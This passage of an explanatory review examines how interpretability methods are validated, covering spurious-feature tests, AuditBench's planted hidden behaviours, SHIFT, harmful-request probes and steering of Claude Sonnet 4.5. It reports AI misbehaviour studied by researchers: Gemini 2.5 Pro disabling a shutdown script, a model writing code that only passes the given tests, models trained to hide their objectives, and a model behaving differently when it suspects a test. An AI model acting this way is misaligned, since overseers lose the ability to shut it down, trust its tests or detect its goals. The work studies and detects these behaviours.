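All four methods marked the tag for the spurious networks, but on the dog photographs they marked it about as clearly for networks that ignored it. An engineer who suspected the tag and saw it highlighted would therefore have learned very little. Some of these false alarms may be partly correct, because the spurious score counts only changed predictions, and a network could respond to the tag without changing its prediction. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

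An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may inspect images that don't contain it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps that spurious and normal networks produced for ordinary images. If the maps look alike, the engineer can't detect the fault from them. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, a weak similarity by the paper's guide.

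The paper concludes that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. This is probably right, although it doesn't follow directly from the low similarities, which show that the maps differed. Gradient maps are noisy, so the maps from two normal networks might differ as much. An engineer who has only one network also can't make this comparison. And a map of an untagged hand can't highlight the tag, however faithful the map is.

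Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for those concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. However, its scores for six ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal a problem. A third approach ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It returned tagged training images, but only for users who already knew to start from a tagged image.

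They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants knew which spurious features to look for and others did not. These are the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not warned | Spurious model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, warned |
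|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only warned participants who used TCAV rejected the spurious model. The paper describes the explanations as ineffective for everyone else, which is a little harsh, because unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, while those who saw no explanation rated both the same. However, the lower rating was still neutral, which would not be enough to stop a hospital from using a faulty model.

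*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective*, published the same year. It proposes another way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown spurious features, and according to its subtitle, some "may be effective". Both papers can be right if the explanations contain a trace of the model's reliance on a spurious feature that a statistical comparison can detect but a person looking at them cannot.

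In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted 12 triggers of three types in image classifiers. They tested 16 saliency methods, which often failed to identify the trigger even under ideal conditions, with direct access to images containing it. They also tested seven methods that generate new images to which the network responds strongly. In principle, these methods can reveal a trigger absent from the available images.

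### Language models with a hidden habit

In similar tests on language models, an investigator must find what another researcher planted. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four human teams discovered it. But people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaces the human teams with AI agents, so researchers can measure over many attempts whether a tool raises the success rate.

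In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of this kind from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. For each behaviour, they trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess to its behaviour, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models in all.

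To check that the planting had worked, they ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. The investigator was a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always talk to the model it was investigating and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any of them was right. This test is fairly lenient, since a generic list that includes flattery would be right about some models without any investigation.

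| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that someone else began, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the top three tools uses the model's internals. Without the helper model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. Activation oracles and a second kind of steering did best among the interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, as did the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into predicted words.

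### Good evidence that does not help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator, by checking whether the tools' output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to raise the investigator's success rate. One reason is that the investigator often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-completion tool, the investigator never called it.

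A tool can also distract the investigator. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads. In other cases, the investigator had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. The SAE output included latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

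These failures show that a tool needs more than accurate output to be usable, but they also depend partly on the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same SAE output, so the low success rates are better evidence about a tool combined with Haiku 4.5 than about the tool itself.

SAEs did help with one model, which was biased against AI regulation. The investigator found the bias in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE, compared with 1 of 16 without any extra tool. It found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two tools that used a helper model. However, Sheshadri and colleagues had chosen the SAE's filter settings using this model and 11 others set aside for developing their tools. A method tuned on a planted behaviour may do worse on a new one.

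### How the planting affects the result

The benefit of interpretability tools depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the average by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points.

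Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, isolated this effect by planting the same habit in several ways and adjusting the training until each model showed it about equally often. They used three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's replies.

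Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the usual training texts leaves a recognisable trace, whereas the second model learns the habit from ordinary-looking replies. Habits were also often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training data instead of adding them afterwards. The models were small, with about a billion parameters, but the differences between training methods were much larger than those from reordering the training data.

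Other work also suggests that planted behaviours are unusually easy to isolate. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* finds that fine-tuning changes the weights mostly in a few directions. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers planted false facts using documents that tended to present them as surprising. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs was often enough to reveal the planted fact, but a real hidden motive is unlikely to be marked as surprising in this way.

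When a tool finds nothing in a model with a planted behaviour, the behaviour may be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built from Qwen3-14B, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model.

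### Whether failing an easy test matters

Yang and Kim accept that success on their images doesn't guarantee success on natural ones, but argue that a method that fails an easier test will probably fail harder ones. *InterpBench* makes the same argument about circuits in language models.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) is a well-known precedent from neuroscience. It applied popular methods for analysing brain data to a classic computer chip that engineers understand completely. In one analysis, Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and checked which of three video games would still start. Some transistors were essential to only one game, but calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be a mistake, because it performs a simple operation that isn't specific to that game. The methods found structure in the data but didn't explain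 how the chip processes information.

This is good reason to doubt that the same analyses would explain a brain by themselves. But a method could fail on a chip because of the ways a chip differs from a brain. Similarly, a method could fail on an artificial model because of the ways it differs from a natural one. For example, researchers usually train an SAE on the original language model and then apply it to a copy with a planted behaviour. The SAE may have no latent for something the original model never did, although it might have one for a behaviour the original had learned naturally.

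Planting a behaviour can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens revealed the planted behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (correlation 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). They also retrained a second set of models with a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on those whose abilities recovered most. Testing the logit lens only on damaged models would therefore underestimate how well it works.

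Damage to a model doesn't always make a behaviour harder to find. Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients' race, gender and age in medical models. A method related to the logit lens revealed more of the race bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more conversational ability. All of these results are correlations, so something else about the training could explain them.

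How much a failure counts against a method therefore depends on how often methods that work on real models would fail the artificial test. Suppose 90% of them would pass, along with 40% of methods that don't work on real models. A failure then lowers the probability that a method works on real models from, say, 50% to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.6), or about 14%. If the artificial models are so unusual that only half of the working methods would pass, a failure lowers it only to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.6), or about 45%.

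Nobody knows these rates for current benchmarks. To estimate them, researchers would have to test the same methods on behaviours that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) takes a step in this direction by measuring how much a tool improves an AI agent's predictions of a model's ordinary behaviour, because it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones.

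## Practical tasks as validation

Practical tasks have goals that researchers can state without mentioning interpretability, such as removing a bias from a classifier or making a language model more honest. These tasks don't need a built-in right answer, as benchmarks with planted features do. Anyone can check whether a method helped with the task, but it is harder to say what its success implies about the model.

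### Marks's case for practical tasks

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, has made perhaps the strongest argument for validating methods on practical tasks. He worries that some findings are illusory, like saliency maps that look just as convincing for a network with random weights. Others may be true but too trivial to be useful, such as a hypothetical discovery that a rare numerical error makes GPT-2's embedding of one phrase 1.00001 times too large.

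If a finding lets researchers solve a problem that nobody could solve without it, even a toy problem, the finding is less likely to be illusory or trivial. An illusory finding should fail when somebody relies on it, and a trivial one shouldn't help. Marks also points out that researchers mostly invented controls such as random networks after an illusion had fooled people. A practical task might catch an illusion that nobody has thought of yet.

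The comparison has to include methods that don't use interpretability. If a new method uses a model's activations and some data about honesty to make the model more honest, it should be compared with asking the model to be honest, putting the data in the prompt, and fine-tuning on the data. "Find the circuit for this behaviour" doesn't count as a practical task because only interpretability methods can be used for it.

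Marks distinguishes three grades of demonstration:

- In a fair fight, every method works under the same restrictions, which may be artificial. For example, nobody may collect new data.
- With no holds barred, the rivals can do anything, including collecting the missing data.
- In the wild, the method solves a problem that comes up in real use.

He asks researchers only for the first, which he thinks provides most of the evidence that a finding is real. The other two also depend on which problems are likely to arise, which he thinks conceptual arguments can partly settle. The weak point of a fair fight is that researchers choose the restrictions and can keep adding them until no serious rival is left.

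### SHIFT and the deleted words

Marks's own example is SHIFT, a method on which SAEBench later based its score for removing spurious correlations. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on a small language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced test set, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession only 61.9% of the time, but matched their gender 87.4% of the time.

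To apply SHIFT, they first estimated which SAE latents most affected the classifier's accuracy, and found 67. One of the researchers then looked at the texts that activated each latent and the words it made more likely, and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. They set those 55 to zero and, in one variant, also retrained the classifier on the same biased data. They never used labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors.

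| Method | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Profession correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier is least accurate. The concept bottleneck was the only reasonable competing method Marks could think of that worked under the same restrictions. It classifies a text only by how closely the model's activations match a list of concepts.

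Marks later learned that a simpler method, deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training a classifier, was competitive with SHIFT. Word deletion might fail on a subtler bias, but Marks points out that SHIFT might too. Until someone finds a task where SHIFT works and word deletion doesn't, he will worry that SHIFT is just "fancy token deletion".

It turned out that a method can get a good score on this task without any information about the model's internals. The latents may still have represented gender. When Marks and colleagues instead used the balanced labels to choose which 55 latents to remove, accuracy on professions was the same 88.5%, so the human judgments were informative. But SHIFT's success is much weaker evidence for this than it seemed when the concept bottleneck was the only comparison.

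Marks still thinks that interpretability could help with this kind of problem. His rule of thumb is that ordinary training can fix any fault that people can easily observe in a model's behaviour, so interpretability is unlikely to outperform it at controlling faults such as flattery. Interpretability has a better chance when the necessary data don't exist. If all the X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, a classifier may learn to recognise the hospital. Collecting better data could mean moving sick patients.

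### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team that had spent much of the previous year on SAEs adopted a similar position. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks. The researchers now start with a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping future models from acting differently when tested. Since those models don't exist yet, they choose a proxy task on a current model, such as suppressing the same behaviour where it already occurs. They consider a proxy good if success would convince them that they had made progress towards the goal.

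They also recommend trying the simplest methods first. For example, while solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, without examining its activations, and it suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. They predicted that clarifying this would change its behaviour, and when the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Another group found that some coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

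The programme is partly a reaction to the team's experience with SAEs. They had measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. They reduced the reconstruction error, but couldn't say how that affected anything they wanted to use an SAE for.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a practical test of their own, detecting whether a user wanted something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to comply. Other prompts became harmless because of an added instruction, such as one asking only how many words the text contained. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new harmless instructions.

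They expected SAEs to help with the unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less prone to shortcuts. But an ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fit it and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but was clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

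The SAEs had also lost relevant information, which choosing better latents would not recover. On familiar prompts, a linear probe trained on their reconstructions scored only 0.002 below one trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts the gap was 0.048.

This is good evidence against using these SAEs to detect harmful requests. It is weaker evidence about whether SAEs find a model's real concepts, because the baseline scored 0.999, which left almost no room for an SAE to do better. The SAEs also helped improve the baseline, since one latent revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Before training the final probes, the researchers removed this and other formatting differences, which the linear probe might otherwise have learned. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found such faults without SAEs, so simpler methods might have revealed these too.

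Smith and colleagues became unsure whether even a perfect SAE should have won the comparison. "Harmful intent" may not correspond to a few concepts in the model, and an SAE that represents every concept would also have latents for the misleading ones. Marks similarly objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on few concepts, which could be false even if the SAE were perfect. He would rather test how well a person can reject irrelevant latents, as in SHIFT. That seems a fairer test of interpretability, since Smith and colleagues selected the latents statistically and nobody had to understand them.

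The team says it would not have changed direction because of this result alone. Other groups had also reported poor results for SAEs in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and clear successes were rare. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

### What steering revealed in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Google DeepMind's main example of the pragmatic approach is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's tests, but it often remarked that it was being tested. According to Google DeepMind, subtracting a direction for recognising tests revealed misaligned behaviour roughly 8% of the time. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published with the model in 2025, supports a more cautious reading.

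The main experiment used 100 scenarios in which the model could do something unethical, such as deleting incriminating files while the logs were off. Without steering, the model mentioned a test in over 80% of them and misbehaved in none. The researchers then steered it away from each of 14 vectors. Ten were SAE latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four was the difference in activation between two prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

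Steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. The most effective vector raised the rate of misaligned actions to 8–9%, while most of the others produced between 1% and 5%, or none. Because that figure is the highest of 14 results, at a steering strength the researchers had adjusted to produce visible effects, it isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves when nobody is testing it.

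Steering may have created the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Several of Anthropic's results bear on this:

- **Random latents.** Steering against ten random SAE latents, scaled to the same length as the other SAE vectors, reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no misaligned actions. This is evidence against general disruption.
- **Normal activity.** In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, without steering, four of the latents weakly predicted which responses were misaligned, even among those that didn't mention a test. The latents may therefore play some part in the model's ordinary behaviour.
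- **Other scenarios.** On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, steering produced one or a few misaligned actions. In scenarios about financial crime, it produced none.
- **An older model.** Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the main scenarios without any steering, so the newer model did no worse even when steered.

The random control has two weaknesses. Even if a quarter of all latents could cause misaligned actions, there would be about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) that ten random ones would all fail to do so. The control also matched only the lengths of the SAE vectors, but according to Google DeepMind, the best method used a vector from a single pair of prompts, and Anthropic scaled those vectors differently.

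The financial crime result suggests that the vectors don't simply make the model unethical. If they did, they should have caused misconduct there too. The model mentioned a test in only 10% of those scenarios, so there was less suspicion to remove. But the scenarios may also have been less tempting, or the model may have recognised the tests without mentioning them.

A vector might mix recognition of tests with ethical restraint, so that subtracting it removes both. This is the hardest possibility to exclude. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely because the prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. Anthropic also suggests that recognising a test might make the model more likely to apply its principles, in which case the two would be closely linked in the model itself.

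Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted the files without discussion, which Anthropic says is unusual when models misbehave naturally in such scenarios. A classifier removed garbled responses from the results, but a fluent response can still be badly reasoned.

A stronger control would use two models with known behaviour, one trained to misbehave only when it thinks it is not being tested, and one trained to behave well whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If the same steering made both models misbehave, the steering would be causing at least some of the misbehaviour. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models that act differently under evaluation, and such a model could serve as the first of the two.

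The experiment was useful to an auditor despite this uncertainty, because it gave Anthropic a reason to question the score of zero and develop more realistic tests. In its assessment of the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far the effects on behaviour have been modest.

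### When researchers optimise the proxy

Researchers who choose a practical goal can still pursue the score at the goal's expense. Google DeepMind's example is a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" in its reasoning. It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss strategic deception. The team recommends testing on different data, looking for ways to score well without achieving the goal, and replacing the proxy if it no longer tracks the goal. This advice is sensible, but the goal usually concerns future models, so researchers can't directly check whether the proxy tracks it.

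If the researchers in the audit had searched for the vector that caused the most misconduct, they would probably have found one that causes misconduct directly. Google DeepMind notes that they should instead optimise how well steering suppresses recognition of tests, and not optimise the misconduct rate, so that it can serve as evidence. It's unclear how strictly Anthropic kept the two measures apart, because the system card says only that the researchers tuned the steering strength to maximise "observable effects".

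Jack Lindsey, whose team ran the steering experiment, is wary of relying too much on objective tasks because he finds them useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research. The audit experiment began with curiosity about what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Google DeepMind accepts that this approach works for Lindsey's team, which has early access to new models and good judgment about what to pursue, but doubts that most researchers are in the same position.

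### Usefulness without understanding

A method can also work for reasons nobody understands. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares this to fixing a program by changing settings until the error disappears. The fix may hold, but nobody knows what would break it. He thinks understanding why a safety method works makes it more likely to keep working on very different future models, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

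Gao argues that ambitious interpretability work does get feedback, because researchers can replace a model's activations with the values their explanations predict and measure how much performance falls. He concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones, but he sees this as room for progress. These tests measure faithfulness more directly than most practical tasks do, but a score of zero doesn't show researchers how to improve a method.

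Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can test understanding if it tests a new prediction. In one project, researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders its approach. The researchers guessed that the base model could already reconsider but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to steer the base model towards reconsidering. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

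The result supports the explanation because the prediction could easily have failed. If the base model had lacked the ability to reconsider, better timing would not have helped much. Finding a vector that stops a model from saying "I don't know" is easy by contrast, so it is weak evidence for any explanation. Hidden-objective audits are also meant to test understanding, but Google DeepMind points out that investigators in the original exercise could search data that included the suspicious training documents. Some of them succeeded through what amounted to a clever text search.

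### Research without an application yet

Another objection is that important science often has no application at first. One critic, replying to Google DeepMind, asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. David Bau similarly argues for curiosity-driven research, since nobody knows which techniques will turn out to be useful.

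*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists interpretability findings that later improved AI systems. For example, the discovery of induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better designs for another kind of language model. The original work might have failed a test of immediate usefulness. But the list includes only successes, so it doesn't show how often such research leads to improvements.

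Google DeepMind agrees that part of the field should do curiosity-driven research, though its team members disagree about how much. It argues that such work already attracts more researchers than its value justifies. As a compromise, it suggests exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that could confirm the finding. Failing to find such a task is a reason to move on, but only weak evidence that the finding is false.

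### Judging interpretability by what people can do with it

Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), want the field to adopt usefulness as a standard. They call work actionable if its insights guide decisions towards some goal outside interpretability. They assess this by how precisely the work specifies an action and how well experiments support it. A claim like "This could inform safety research" would rate low on both. They rate the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit high on both.

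They object to "grading on a curve", in which interpretability methods are compared only with one another. They don't require every paper to have an immediate application, and they agree with Bau that exploratory work is necessary. Their criteria include whether a method outperforms prompting and fine-tuning, works across different models, and leaves unrelated abilities intact. For explanations aimed at users, they also ask whether the explanations help people make better decisions.

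Orgad and colleagues list faithfulness as a separate criterion, which they would test by intervening on the components that an explanation identifies and checking for the predicted changes. Since a tool can be useful without being faithful, the two claims need different experiments:

| Case | To validate the tool for its use | To validate its account of the model |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | Try it on a bias that deleting words cannot remove | Check that the "gender" latents affect the classifier's answers even when a biography contains no gendered words |
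| Probe for harmful requests | Measure missed attacks and false alarms on new kinds of prompt | Change what the probe reads and see whether the model treats the request differently |
| Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Check whether misconduct under steering predicts misconduct in realistic use | Show that the same vector causes no misconduct in a model that behaves well whether or not it suspects a test |

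A company that only wants to block harmful requests can rely on the experiments in the middle column. It would also need those in the right column before claiming, for instance, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it recognised the tests.
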